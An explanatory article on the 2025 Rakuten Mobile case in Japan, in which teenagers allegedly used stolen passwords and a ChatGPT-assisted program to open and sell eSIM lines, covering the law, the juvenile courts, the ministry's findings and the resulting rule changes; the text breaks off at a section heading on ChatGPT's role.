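# The 2025 Rakuten Mobile fraud case in Japan: teenagers, stolen passwords and ChatGPT

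## Phone lines, stolen passwords and the law in Japan

The Rakuten Mobile fraud case became public in February 2025, when Tokyo's Metropolitan Police Department (MPD) arrested three boys aged 14 to 16. Police suspect the boys of logging into other people's accounts at Rakuten Mobile, one of Japan's four mobile network operators, with IDs and passwords they bought online. According to The Japan Times, the boys allegedly used their own program, which drew on ChatGPT, to open new phone lines through those accounts. They then allegedly sold the lines for cryptocurrency.

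### Why a line in someone else's name has a price

A SIM is the chip that identifies a subscriber to a mobile network. An eSIM does the same job as data. The operator sends a code, usually a QR code, and the customer scans it with their phone to activate the line. (A line here means one subscription with its own number; a customer can hold several.) The operator doesn't mail a card, and anyone who has the QR code can pass it on as an image. An official of the National Police Agency told a government working group that police had found about 2,700 such codes on the boys' side. The minutes appear in *不適正利用対策に関するワーキンググループ（第９回）* (2025), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which regulates Japan's telecoms companies.

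Phone lines are valuable to fraudsters largely because they can receive text messages. Messaging apps and payment services commonly text a code to a phone before they open an account, so a fraudster can use each new number to open another account. If the number is registered to someone else, police who trace the account are led to that person.

The agency told the working group that it had identified 244 SIMs used in investment and romance scams on social media for April to September 2024. Of these, 185 were data SIMs that could receive texts but not carry ordinary calls, and sellers had not checked the buyer's identity for 110 of them. Most of the other 75 were prepaid SIMs for foreign visitors, who had shown foreign identity papers that sellers could hardly verify. The agency counted only SIMs linked to services that require a texted code, so the figures don't measure how often fraudsters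 do without such a code.

Identity checks on phone lines do help investigators. The agency described one such case at an earlier meeting in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *不適正利用対策に関するワーキンググループ（第７回）* (2025). Police looked up the phone number behind a thief's account on a site for trading video game accounts, and it led them to a person who received verification codes for others. Police caught that person because the phone company had checked the customer's identity when the line was taken out.

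In *携帯音声通信事業者による契約者等の本人確認等及び携帯音声通信役務の不正な利用の防止に関する法律の一部を改正する法律*, two MIC officials, 園部 and 近藤, trace the illicit trade in phone lines to the "it's me" phone scams that spread from 2003, whose perpetrators often used phones and bank accounts in other people's names. In response, a 2005 law made identity checks compulsory for voice lines. Police estimated that the boys earned about ¥7.5 million from at least 2,500 lines, according to The Japan Times, or about ¥3,000 ($20) a line on average. The police agency told the working group that another suspect had bought some of the SIMs and committed ticket fraud.

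### How passwords leak and why they work elsewhere

Thieves steal credentials, meaning user IDs and passwords, by copying a website's customer database or using malicious software to collect the passwords saved on a home computer. They also use phishing pages, which imitate a real login screen so that people type their details into them. In the game-account case, the thief sent another user to a phishing page during talks over a sale, captured the user's ID and password, then logged in and took the money in the account. Sellers combine stolen credentials into long lists and offer them in forums and chat groups. The boys allegedly bought theirs from someone they had met on Telegram, a messaging app.

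Credential stuffing means trying usernames and passwords leaked from one service on another, usually with a program. It works because people reuse passwords. If a customer uses the same email address and password for a small online shop and a phone account, a breach at the shop exposes the phone account too, even though the phone company itself leaked nothing. Nearly all attempts fail, but the method is still worthwhile for attackers because each attempt takes almost no effort.

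A large list of stolen IDs and passwords can yield very few working logins. The boys held about 3 billion ID and password pairs, according to the police agency. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) later stated in a written instruction to Rakuten Mobile, *通信の秘密の保護、漏えい報告書の提出及びコンプライアンス・リスク管理体制構築の徹底について（指導）* (2025), that the group had obtained the IDs of at least 4,609 of the company's customers. That is roughly one customer for every 650,000 pairs. The ratio is only an indication, because lists of this size tend to contain many duplicates and dead accounts, and the company could not confirm that each password was correct. MIC also left open how the group had obtained the credentials that worked.

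The police agency drew a blunt lesson for companies: they should design their services on the assumption that IDs and passwords have already leaked.

### One login, several lines

Existing Rakuten Mobile customers could order another eSIM line by entering an ID and password on the application page, without submitting identity documents, according to an instruction from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). This additional-line rule assumed that the company had already checked the customer's identity and that anyone who knew the password was that customer. Japanese regulations permitted the shortcut for second and later voice lines.

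According to the police agency, account holders who had passed an identity check for a financial service could also use the shortcut, and the company asked for no further proof when it issued the new SIM. The agency's official thought a new identity check or an extra login step would have prevented the fraud.

Other operators had chosen to be stricter. At the April meeting, NTT Docomo, one of Rakuten Mobile's larger rivals, reported that it repeated the full check for extra lines, with exceptions such as smartwatches. All eleven smaller operators that answered a survey by their trade committee reported the same. The law did not limit the number of lines per person, but a voluntary industry standard set a maximum of five voice lines.

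Rakuten Mobile allowed up to 15 lines per customer, according to Townsend's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT to steal over 1,000*, a games news site article that relays the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper's reporting, but the boys told police that they had filled accounts up to a limit of ten. The company explained its limit by saying that one relative often holds the whole family's contracts, which keeps the bills together, pools the loyalty points and leaves the paperwork to whoever is best with phones. Rakuten Mobile had about 4% of the market, and customers with six or more lines held tens of thousands of its lines.

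Suppose a woman with one Rakuten Mobile line uses the same password on a shopping site, and it leaks from there. Someone logs into her phone account and orders an eSIM. The system treats the order as hers and issues the line. The intruder repeats this until the account reaches its line limit, gaining 14 new lines if the limit is 15, or nine if it is ten. Each line has its own number and receives its own texts, so 14 lines could support 14 accounts on a single messaging app, all traceable to her. With a limit of 15, ten such stolen logins would yield 140 lines.

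It is less clear how much of the real fraud followed this exact route. Police built criminal cases on about 100 of the 2,700 eSIMs, and 17 of those were voice lines that the company had added without an identity check. This implies that the rest were data SIMs, which could also be obtained with a stolen password and for which the law then required no identity check. Rakuten Mobile offered data SIMs only to holders of its group's credit card and relied on the card company's knowledge of them, which fits the police remark about financial services.

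### Unauthorized access and computer fraud

In Japanese law the login and the contract that follows it are separate offences.

The *Act on Prohibition of Unauthorized Computer Access* (1999), available in English from Japanese Law Translation, makes it an offence to enter someone else's identification code into a computer over a telecommunications line and thereby gain a use of the computer that its access controls restrict. There is no offence if the system's operator or the code's owner has agreed. A successful login is enough, even if it causes no damage and brings no profit. The maximum penalty is three years' imprisonment or a fine of ¥1 million.

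The same statute also makes it a crime to obtain another person's code in order to log in with it, or to store a wrongfully obtained code for that purpose. Either offence carries up to one year in prison or a fine of up to ¥500,000. A buyer of stolen passwords can therefore break the law before trying any of them.

Computer fraud is a Penal Code offence. Ordinary fraud, under Article 246 of Japanese Law Translation's *Penal Code* (1907), consists in defrauding another person, and an automated order page is not a person. Article 246-2 deals with computers. In the variant that fits this case, it has three elements:

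- someone feeds false data or unauthorized commands into a computer that another person uses for business;
- this creates a false electronic record about the acquisition, loss or alteration of property rights;
- the offender, or someone else, illegally profits from it.

If the police account is correct, the false data would be the claim to be the existing customer, the false record would be the new contract, and the profit would be a working phone line. The offence carries up to ten years in prison, with no option of a fine instead, and an attempt is also punishable.

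### Suspects aged 14 to 16

These maximums matter only if a case reaches a criminal court, and teenagers' cases go to a family court first. Criminal responsibility in Japan begins at 14, according to UNAFEI (2026), a United Nations crime prevention institute in Tokyo. An act by a younger child is not legally a crime.

The *Juveniles Act* (1948), as published by Japanese Law Translation, covers everyone under 20. A prosecutor who finds grounds to suspect a juvenile of a crime must send the case to the family court. An investigating officer there looks into the young person's character, history, family and surroundings. Meanwhile, the court may hold the juvenile in an assessment centre, normally for up to four weeks, but for up to eight in some cases where it needs to hear witnesses or experts. After the inquiry, the court either closes the case or opens a hearing.

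The public cannot attend the hearing. Under the Act, the judge should conduct it "cordially and amicably" and encourage the juvenile to reflect. Prosecutors normally do not attend either, but the court may bring one in to help establish the facts if the offence carries more than three years in prison, as computer fraud does but unauthorized access does not. Victims may ask to watch only in cases of death or injury, which rules out a defrauded phone company and its customers. They can ask the court for its decision and a summary of the reasons, but the court can refuse if it thinks disclosure would harm the juvenile's development.

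After a hearing, the court may decide that no measure is necessary or refer the case to the child welfare authorities. It may also order protective measures, which means probation, placement in a child welfare institution or foster home, or committal to a juvenile training school. If the court thinks punishment is appropriate, it sends the case back to the prosecutor, and a trial follows in almost the same form as an adult's. For a 16-year-old, the Act presumes that the case will go back to the prosecutor only if a deliberate crime has killed someone. In a fraud case, the court has discretion over whether to send it back, and the evidence could come out in open court only if it does.

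Article 61 of the Act bans newspapers and other publications from printing an article or photograph from which readers could infer who the juvenile is by name, age, occupation, home or appearance. The Act sets no penalty for breaking this ban. The Japan Times described the three boys by age, school year and prefecture.

### Where the facts come from

Since the suspects are anonymous and the family court sits in private, most of the public record consists of what police told reporters. The Japan Times attributes its account of the boys' admissions, one boy's leading role in writing the program and how they spent the proceeds to unnamed "police sources". The reported admissions are investigators' summaries of interviews, which no defence lawyer has publicly answered and which have not been tested at a public trial.

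Some claims are better sourced than others, even within a single news story. *Japanese teens arrested for using AI to create illegal phone contracts*, an Agence France-Presse report carried by the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, cites a police spokesman for the arrest of two of the boys, but cites the Yomiuri Shimbun and other media for the program made with ChatGPT. Details also changed as outlets repeated one another. That report describes two high school students and one younger boy, while The Japan Times describes one high school student and two younger boys. Townsend wrote of about 2 billion Rakuten Mobile IDs, which is many times the population of Japan. The Japan Times gave 3.3 billion sets of IDs and passwords without tying them to one company, which is far more plausible for a list that merges many leaks.

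The police agency's statements to the working group are firmer, because an official made them on the record and the ministry published them. They are still the police version, and the agency was using the case to argue for compulsory identity checks on data SIMs. MIC's instruction to Rakuten Mobile is based instead on the company's own report and the ministry's questioning of it. The instruction supports the central claim that between November 2023 and February 2025 a group of boys used customers' credentials to open eSIM lines while posing as those customers, but it does not mention ChatGPT or any other AI. Evidence from outside the police therefore supports the accounts of the fraud and the weak check behind it, while the accounts of who wrote the program, and with what help, come from investigators.

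## What the police said: the scheme, its scale and the charges

### From online games to a trade in phone lines

The three boys lived in different prefectures and met through online games. The eldest, aged 16, was in his first year of high school in Gifu. The other two, aged 15 and 14, were in their last year of junior high school in Shiga and Tokyo. The fullest account of the allegations is in *サイバーセキュリティレポート 2025.03* (2025), a monthly review by the security company NTTセキュリティ・ジャパン that draws on the Yomiuri, Asahi and Mainichi newspapers.

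According to the police, the scheme began in December 2023. The boys bought about 3.3 billion ID and password pairs, for Rakuten Mobile and many other services, from their contact on Telegram. The 16-year-old picked out the pairs for Rakuten Mobile and logged in with them. With ChatGPT's help, he had written a program that went through the company's sign-up steps automatically, and he allegedly used it to take out mobile lines through other people's accounts.

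Little is known about the seller of the passwords. A commentary from The Japan News, an English-language daily, expressed hope that the police would find out who this person was and why they had so many credentials. The commentary appears in The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children*, which also reports that the boys chose Rakuten Mobile because of its additional-line rule.

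The boys advertised the lines on Telegram and took payment in cryptocurrency. The Japan Times describes the buyers as "several people", while NTTセキュリティ・ジャパン says they were criminal groups. Both descriptions could be right, and they suggest that the boys sold in bulk to a few buyers. The boys allegedly spent the proceeds at online casinos and on game consoles.

### Roles and reported motives

Investigators described the 16-year-old as the leader. He allegedly sorted the passwords, led the writing of the program and ran it. The press accounts contain almost no details about what the two younger boys did. They omit, for example, who dealt with the buyers and how the three divided the money.

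The boys' reported motives are mostly about status. One of the three told police he had hoped that an elaborate crime of his own design would get him noticed on social media, according to The Japan Times, which does not say which boy. NTTセキュリティ・ジャパン attributes a very similar remark to the 16-year-old, but The Star attributes it to a junior high school student, who also told investigators, "We targeted Rakuten, which had lax identity verification procedures." Townsend also reports that a junior high school student said the boys boasted about the scheme on social media because they wanted respect.

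Two of the boys may have made similar statements, or reporters may have attributed one remark from a police briefing to different boys. If a 14- or 15-year-old spoke of planning a sophisticated crime, that would suggest he was a partner, but if the 16-year-old said it, the others could have been following him.

None of the quoted remarks mentions money, which is a little odd for a business that allegedly brought in ¥7.5 million. The reported spending on casinos and consoles suggests that the boys cared about the income too.

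### What the figures count

The number of lines in the case varies from one report to the next, partly because the figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 lines | Lines in the allegation behind the first arrests | May to August 2024 | The Japan Times |
| At least about 2,500 lines | Lines that police believe the boys obtained and sold | About six months from December 2023 | The Japan Times |
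| Over 1,000 lines | Lines the boys opened, in early press reports | Not given | Townsend, relaying the Yomiuri Shimbun |
| About 2,700 QR codes | eSIM codes that police found on the boys' side | Not given | National Police Agency |

The 105 lines equal about 4% of the 2,500, but many of them may not be included in that figure. The 2,500 figure covers six months from December 2023, ending around the close of May 2024, while the arrest allegation covers May to August 2024. The two periods overlap by a few weeks at most. The police agency's numbers give a similar share, with criminal cases on about 100 of the 2,700 eSIMs.

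To prove unauthorized access, investigators have to tie a particular login to a suspect and show that the account holder had not agreed to it. This is a lot of work even for a hundred lines, and a longer list would probably change little in a family court, which considers the young person's circumstances as well as the offence. Such a small share therefore doesn't mean that police doubted the rest.

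If the boys obtained 2,500 lines in six months, they averaged about 14 a day, while the 105 lines in the arrest allegation come to less than one a day over four months. Either the business shrank sharply after the spring of 2024 or, more likely, police chose the cases they could document best.

At an average price of about ¥3,000 a line (¥7.5 million for 2,500 lines), the 105 lines in the first allegation were worth about ¥315,000, or roughly $2,100. Townsend gives the same total income but only "over 1000" lines, which would put the price at up to ¥7,500 a line. "Over 1000" was probably an early minimum that police or reporters later raised, because 2,500 is much closer to the 2,700 codes. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives a larger figure of 7,002, which counts the lines for which the group had obtained login IDs, not the lines it sold.

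The credential figures need similar care. ケータイ Watch's *楽天モバイル、契約数1105万回線を突破* (2026) reports that Rakuten Mobile had 11.05 million lines in November 2026, after adding 1.72 million in a year. Townsend's figure of 2 billion Rakuten Mobile IDs would come to about 180 per line.

It is unclear why one outlet reported 2 billion and others 3.3 billion. The Japan Times says 3.3 billion pairs were found on the boys' computers, while the Agence France-Presse story, as printed in the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula, says the boys bought that many from the Telegram contact. If they also collected passwords elsewhere, only the Japan Times description would be accurate.

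### The first arrests and the stolen card data

A police spokesman told Agence France-Presse that officers had arrested two of the boys on Tuesday, 25 February 2025, on suspicion of unauthorized access and computer fraud. NTT Security Japan dates all three arrests to 27 February. The story broke that day, so the company's analysts may have mistaken the date of the news for the date of the arrests. Alternatively, police may have arrested the third boy a day or two after the others.

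The Japanese school calendar probably explains the disagreement over the boys' schools. The school year runs from April to March, so in late February a 15-year-old can be in either the last year of junior high school or the first year of high school. A reporter who knew only the boys' ages could easily have placed the 15-year-old in the wrong school. NTTセキュリティ・ジャパン and The Japan Times both report that only one of the three was in high school.

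When the first arrests became public, police were already investigating about 10,000 sets of credit card details on the boys' computers. On 18 March they re-arrested the 16-year-old and the junior high school student from Tokyo. In Japan, a re-arrest is a new arrest on a further allegation, often while the suspect is still in custody. Police suspect the two of obtaining about 11,000 sets of card details from an illegal website in the United States and using them to buy game consoles and other goods worth about ¥3.5 million. The boy from Shiga was not part of this allegation.

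The purchases were worth about eleven times as much as the 105 lines in the first allegation, valuing those lines at the average price. The two boys allegedly placed the orders over lines they had opened in other people's names, which suggests a second use for the lines. A shop or card company that traced such an order by its phone line would have reached the account holder first.

The card allegation also casts doubt on an early report in The Peninsula that the boys' program used card details to create the phone contracts, because the allegation of 18 March concerns shopping. It also leaves some uncertainty about how the boys paid for the game consoles. They may have bought some with cryptocurrency and others with stolen cards, or the press may have merged two sets of purchases into one.

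### A fourth boy with the same program

On 19 March, a day after the re-arrests, police arrested a 17-year-old in a joint investigation by the Tokyo and Kanagawa forces. According to Borneo Bulletin's *Fourth teen arrested in Rakuten Mobile fraud case* (2025), another reprint from The Japan News, the boy allegedly logged into Rakuten Mobile's system in April 2024 with the credentials of six people, then opened four lines through one of their accounts. He admitted the allegation and told police he had sold about 100 lines on Telegram for $80 each.

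This case is the clearest sign that the scheme spread beyond the three boys. The 17-year-old had seen their Telegram advertisements for Rakuten Mobile lines, wanted to copy the method and then obtained their program. The Star reports that the program "was passed on" to him, which sounds deliberate, but Borneo Bulletin reports that he acquired it by unspecified means. The three boys' responsibility for his logins would look different depending on whether he bought the program, received it as a favour or took it without their knowledge.

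If he used the program for the logins in April 2024, it was working before the period covered by the three boys' arrest allegation. This fits the police belief that they had been selling lines since the previous winter.

The 17-year-old worked on a much smaller scale. Police found about 35,000 IDs and passwords on his devices, roughly one for every 94,000 pairs in the three boys' collection. His sales would have brought in about $8,000, or ¥1.2 million at the exchange rate of the time, but he charged four times as much per line as the three boys, who averaged about $20. He may have sold single lines to users while they supplied resellers at a discount, but no report explains the difference in price. The formal allegation covers about 4% of the lines he reportedly sold, as it does in the three boys' case.

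His reported motive was also different. He belonged to a group that engaged in online defamation, and according to The Star he used the money to fund its activities. The newspaper does not name the group or its targets. The accounts of his arrest do not suggest that the three younger boys belonged to the group or knew where his money went.

### Other arrests over fraudulent lines

On 11 March 2025 police arrested a 15-year-old high school student in Iwate on suspicion of computer fraud. According to NTT Security Japan, he had obtained a QR code through social media in May 2024 and used it to add a line in someone else's name. He then used the line to send himself about ¥1 million on a live-streaming service that lets viewers send money to performers. He kept about ¥500,000 after the service took its fees. The origin of the money is unclear, and investigators suspect that he was laundering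 it.

The student's phone held more than 30,000 IDs and passwords and several hundred QR codes. The purchase took place while the three boys were allegedly running their scheme, but the account of his arrest names neither the phone company nor the seller of the code. He has no reported link to the Rakuten Mobile suspects.

In a Rakuten Mobile case involving two older suspects, Tokyo police arrested a 19-year-old who ran a website for opening fraudulent lines and a 20-year-old technical college student who used it. Both acknowledged the allegations, according to *Tokyo Police Arrest Teen Site Operator and Student*, an undated summary on the news aggregator Particle.news. The site operated from June to November 2024, accepted cryptocurrency and issued eSIM QR codes. Police estimate that its users opened about 1,000 lines.

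The summary is a weak source, and its figures are hard to interpret. It gives the price as about $150 "per account" and the total income as about ¥600,000. At the exchange rate of the time, this means roughly 27 paid accounts with 37 lines each, more than any Rakuten Mobile customer could hold. The figures make more sense if buyers paid for an account on the site itself and could then open lines through several stolen logins.

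Investigators also believe that the suspects drew on more than 5 million Rakuten customers' credentials from overseas websites. Rakuten Mobile had only about 9.3 million lines in autumn 2025, judging by the growth that ケータイ Watch reported a year later. The 5 million may therefore include people who had an ID with the wider Rakuten group, an e-commerce business, but no phone contract.

Particle.news mentions no contact between the suspects behind this site and the three boys, although both operations used stolen logins to add eSIM lines, both took cryptocurrency, and their periods overlapped in the summer of 2024. The site's operator may have found the weak check independently. The site's 1,000 lines should therefore be counted separately from the boys' 2,500. They are also different from the "over 1,000" in the first reports about the boys.

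The investigation may have led to one further arrest. In December 2025 Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over a cyberattack on the operator of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. He allegedly took about 7.25 million sets of membership data with a program he had made using ChatGPT, according to Adnkronos' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). The security company ImmuniWeb's *teen arrested for the internet cafe operator hack* traces his arrest to the earlier investigation of teenagers accused over Rakuten Mobile. That connection would not mean that he belonged to the group, and he faces no reported allegation over phone lines.

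### No known court outcome

The family courts appear to have published no decision on the three boys or on the 17-year-old who used their program. Newspapers covered the arrests closely in February and March 2025, but the public record ends there. It is unknown whether a court accepted the police account, what measures it ordered, or whether it sent any of the boys back to prosecutors for a criminal trial.

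Such proceedings can last seven months or more. The suspect in the internet cafe case was arrested seven months before July 2026, when his juvenile hearing was still under way, according to the Jiji Press story *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator*. By December 2026, 21 months had passed since the first Rakuten Mobile arrests, so the family court has probably finished with the three boys.

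The 20-year-old student is the only Rakuten Mobile suspect too old for the Juveniles Act. If prosecutors charged the student, the case would go to an ordinary criminal court, where the public could hear the police evidence about the website.

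## What the telecoms ministry found and what rules changed

The boys' cases went to closed family courts, but much of Rakuten Mobile's conduct is on the public record. On 19 August 2025 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) sent the company administrative guidance, a written instruction that carries no fine, over the exposure of customers' call records and its delay in reporting it. Under the additional-line rule, customers could add lines with only an ID and password. The ministry took up that rule with the whole industry rather than ordering a change in the guidance.

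### 7,002 lines and 4,609 people

MIC relied on a report that Rakuten Mobile filed on 15 July 2025, along with company documents, written answers and interviews. It concluded that several boys had obtained customer IDs, and passwords that seemed to match, for at least 7,002 lines held by 4,609 people. The group used stolen logins to open eSIM lines between November 2023 and February 2025.

The 7,002 figure is the number of lines held by customers whose IDs the group had, not the number of fraudulent contracts, which MIC did not give. Rakuten Mobile told the ministry that it did not know how many IDs and passwords the group had in total. It also could not confirm that every password worked. The boys may therefore have been able to enter fewer than 4,609 customers' accounts, if some passwords were wrong, or more, if the group had passwords the company did not know about.

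The ministry's "group" may also include more people than the three boys police arrested first. The ministry did not say how many members the group had, and the period it gave starts a month earlier than the one in the police account. The 17-year-old who used the same program could be a member.

### Why the ministry called it a leak

In February 2025, Rakuten Mobile said that no data had leaked from inside the company. That may well be true of the passwords, since the boys allegedly bought them online, but the ministry identified a leak of other data.

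The ID and password that a customer used to order a line also opened "my Rakuten Mobile", the customer's personal account page. Anyone with the login could see which numbers the customer had called or exchanged texts with, and how long they had talked.

Japan's Telecommunications Business Act protects the secrecy of communications, including records of who contacted whom and when as well as the content. MIC decided that the group had been able to view such records and that this was enough to count as a leak under Article 4 of the Act. It did not find that the boys had read them, and nothing in the police account suggests that they were interested. Still, several thousand customers could not know who had seen their call records, which can show that someone rang a clinic or a divorce lawyer.

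### A report 110 days later

Carriers must report a leak of this kind to the minister without delay. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) found that Rakuten Mobile knew of the leaked information by 27 February 2025, the day the arrests became news, but first reported it on 17 June, 110 days later. MIC's English summary, *Administrative Guidance for Rakuten Mobile, Inc* (2025), states that the company "neither considered it as a leakage incident nor took any action" in the meantime. The ministry treated the delay as a violation of Article 28.

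During those 110 days, the company's representatives acknowledged the fraud itself at a ministry hearing on 21 April and spoke at another on 16 May. They were there to discuss identity checks. According to MIC, nobody at the company had considered whether the fraud also involved a leak of communications records.

The ministry traced this to how Rakuten Mobile handled incidents. The company's procedure had no step for checking whether communications records had leaked. Its internal rules assigned each category of incident to a department, but the fraudulent contracts did not count as an "incident," so neither the compliance department nor the information security department took charge.

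The president received an early report, but it described the matter as contract fraud and did not come through the channel set by the company's rules. After that, no one informed the board or the director responsible for information incidents. When MIC asked for rules or manuals showing how the company handled incidents in practice, the company could not produce any. MIC thought the response probably depended heavily on the experience of the employees involved.

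Rakuten Mobile proposed adding a leak check to its procedure. MIC wanted a much broader overhaul. It wanted the company to rewrite its rules with lawyers' help, give its compliance department the ability to coordinate other departments, and make responsibility clear at board level. MIC only suggested most of the details, but it set firm reporting deadlines. The company had to submit a plan by 31 October 2025 and a progress report by 30 January 2026, followed by quarterly reports for at least a year, into 2027. Neither the company nor the ministry appears to have published any of these reports, so outsiders cannot tell how much has changed.

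The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) had already issued guidance to Rakuten Mobile twice. *Measures (Administrative Guidance) against Rakuten Mobile, Inc* (2021) instructed the company to protect communications records better after a leak. On 22 November 2023, MIC issued guidance again because Rakuten Mobile had broken the legal duty to check customers' identity. The company had promised new workflows, internal checks and better-qualified staff. According to the ministry, the boys' fraud began in November 2023 as well.

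The 2023 violation was a different problem, since the law allowed the additional-line rule that the boys allegedly exploited. But in its 2025 letter, MIC cited the 2023 promises and called it deeply regrettable that the company's compliance system had not worked.

### The hearings on identity checks

A working group at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications was already studying the misuse of phone services when the case became public. At the group's hearing on 21 April 2025, officials added four topics, three of them on fraudulent contracts, to the seven set in January. They cited record losses from fraud and the Rakuten Mobile case as the reasons.

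The police wanted the strictest rules, with compulsory identity checks on all data SIMs, including those that cannot receive texts. They warned that criminals would move to data SIMs as checks on voice lines tightened. They also said some sellers had issued around a thousand data SIMs to one person.

There was little disagreement that a password alone was too weak a check for ordering additional lines. KDDI and SoftBank, two of Rakuten Mobile's three rival network operators, wanted to keep the quick route but add a second check, such as a one-time password. Rakuten Mobile had just done this. In April 2025 it began texting the customer's existing number when someone ordered another line, and began requiring a one-time password. The text alerts customers to orders they did not make, and the one-time password means a stolen password is no longer enough to complete an order. The company said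 in comments published by MIC later that year that it was still checking how well the new steps worked.

Limits on lines per person were more contentious. Docomo and KDDI allowed five voice lines, while the smaller carriers that answered a survey had limits of two to ten. SoftBank saw no need for a legal limit. Rakuten Mobile also opposed one, mainly because many families put all their lines in one relative's name. It argued that stronger logins would stop the fraud at its source.

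The family argument has some merit. One member of the working group, an information security academic, had two lines and wanted to add the phones of three children, a spouse and a parent. The carrier refused the sixth line without a clear explanation. A customer with a large family might hold eight lines, but that is hardly a reason to let anyone add them with only a password.

Rakuten Mobile also asked for one looser rule, which would let carriers rely on identity checks that banks or other carriers had already done. It said this would help customers switch companies. KDDI thought this was the wrong time, and the working group postponed the idea until it had dealt with stolen passwords.

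### Cost and convenience

Rakuten Mobile said its access logs showed that some customers delayed or abandoned applications when they had to upload identity documents. A working group member who spoke as an ordinary user was not persuaded, saying that people rarely take out phone contracts and that strict checks would make them feel safer. At the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications hearing in May, Docomo raised concerns about inconveniencing customers who add a smartwatch to their phone plan, but acknowledged that the inconvenience might be small because the chip in Japan's My Number identity card had become easy to read.

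Rules for data SIMs were harder to decide, because many of these SIMs go to foreign tourists or into machines such as payment terminals and location trackers. U-NEXT, a video streaming company that also sells mobile services, offered tourists prepaid SIMs that could not receive texts. It said compulsory checks would make this business very difficult to continue, because shop assistants could not reliably tell whether a foreign passport was genuine and one of its sales points was a vending machine. Another member replied that even a record of a forged passport could give investigators a lead.

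The Telecom Services Association, which represents smaller carriers that rent capacity on the big networks, warned that many of Japan's roughly 2,000 such companies would have to adapt. Some might raise prices or leave the market. JCOM, a cable operator with a mobile business, expected higher costs and slower service for corporate customers.

These warnings came from companies that would have to pay for the checks. By March 2025, 24 of the smaller carriers were already voluntarily checking buyers of data SIMs that can send texts, so at least some could manage it. The association's argument was strongest for SIMs without texting, because the police admitted they had no figures on criminal use of those.

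### The new rule on additional lines

MIC (総務省) published the working group's conclusions on 10 September 2025 in *ICTサービスの利用を巡る諸問題に対する利用環境整備に関する報告書*. The group accepted that using a password to open additional lines was convenient, but found that criminals were using this route as a starting point, and called for a stricter ordinance. It was more cautious about limiting the number of lines, recommending that carriers first strengthen their voluntary limits and that the ministry consider a rule if necessary. It also recommended considering a legal duty to check identity for data SIMs, with exceptions so that the rules would not go too far.

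The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications could change the rule on additional lines without going to parliament. It invited comments on a draft that winter and received only 11. The Telecom Services Association supported the change. Another respondent agreed with the aim but wanted time to prepare, and pointed out that the draft suited individuals' online contracts better than company contracts or sales in shops.

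Since April 2026, customers using the simplified route to add a line have had to pass multi-factor authentication, which requires two different kinds of proof, such as a password and possession of a particular phone. This would probably have blocked someone who had only a list of stolen passwords. It offers less protection if a fraudster can also trick the customer into revealing a one-time code.

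The ordinance also left a large gap, because the law did not yet require any check for data SIMs, which probably made up most of the boys' lines. Rakuten Mobile said it had also introduced the text alert and one-time password for additional data lines, although it was not required to.

### The 2026 amendment

To extend identity checks to data SIMs, the government had to amend the 2005 law against the misuse of mobile phones. The cabinet submitted a bill on 24 March 2026, and parliament passed it on 22 May. The amendment takes effect on a date set by the government, no later than a year after its promulgation on 29 May 2026. Its main provisions are these:

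- Carriers must check the identity of people who take out data contracts of the kinds that MIC specifies.
- They must also check existing data customers by a deadline that MIC will set, unless they have already done an equivalent check or the contract includes voice calls.
- They may refuse further lines to an individual who would exceed a number set by MIC.
- When someone signs for a company or another person, the carrier must confirm that they have the authority or position to do so.
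- A police station chief who wants a carrier to verify a customer can ask a messaging app for the phone number behind an account.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) still had to settle much of the detail by ordinance. In July 2026 its working group recommended covering data SIMs only if they can receive texts. SIMs in machines would be exempt if technical restrictions prevented their misuse, but printing "for IoT devices" on the packet would not be enough. Visitors without a home in Japan could prove their identity with a passport alone. Rakuten Mobile told the April 2025 hearing that all its data SIMs could handle texts, so the new duty would apply to them.

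The recommended limit is five voice lines and five text-capable data lines with each carrier. Carriers may refuse requests above the limit but don't have to, and a customer could have more lines with a legitimate reason, for example by registering the relatives who use them. The combined limit of ten equals the number of lines the boys said they could open on a Rakuten Mobile account. In a case like this one, the identity check would be a much stronger safeguard than the limit.

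The MIC officials who drafted the bill explain that it gives carriers this right because some of them have a statutory duty to provide service. A carrier that refused a sixth line on its own initiative risked breaking that duty, which had discouraged some carriers from enforcing limits.

A lower house committee took up the complaints about cost in a resolution attached to the amendment. The committee asked the government to listen to the industry and avoid an excessive burden, especially from checks on existing customers. It also asked the government to act promptly on identity checks for social media accounts, which the amendment does not cover.

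### Which changes stem from the case

Ministry documents link the case to some of these changes much more closely than to others.

| Change | In force | Link to the Rakuten Mobile case |
|---|---|---|
| Text alert and one-time password at Rakuten Mobile | April 2025 | Direct: the company cited the fraud |
| Multi-factor authentication for additional lines | April 2026 | Strong: the working group used police evidence from the case |
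| Identity checks on data SIMs | By late May 2027 | Partial: the case supported an existing proposal |
| Right to refuse lines above a limit | By late May 2027 | Partial: the working group discussed the case, but the drafters cite resale in general |
| Chip-based identity checks, online and in shops | April 2026 and April 2027 | None stated: the plan dates from 2023 |

On 25 February 2025, two days before the arrests became news, a panel of the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed considering compulsory checks for data SIMs. The government's anti-fraud plan of 22 April mentioned people who had used stolen IDs and passwords to obtain large numbers of SIMs, including data SIMs. It named no company, but the description fits the boys' alleged scheme.

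By the time of the amendment, the argument for identity checks rested mostly on phone and online fraud in general, which cost victims about ¥326 billion ($2.2 billion) in 2025. The drafters do not name Rakuten Mobile, but cite a police survey that found 708 data SIMs in fraud investigations between September 2024 and May 2025. Police could confirm that the seller had checked the buyer's identity for only 30 of them. That would have been a strong case for checks even without the three boys' fraud.

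The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications changed the rules for shops because forged identity cards had become so convincing that staff could not recognize them by eye. Under an ordinance issued on 27 July 2026, shops must normally read the chip in a customer's identity document from 1 April 2027. If they don't, they must confirm the customer's address by post. The new rules would not have affected the boys' alleged method, which did not involve showing anyone an identity card.

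## How much ChatGPT mattered, and the Japanese debate

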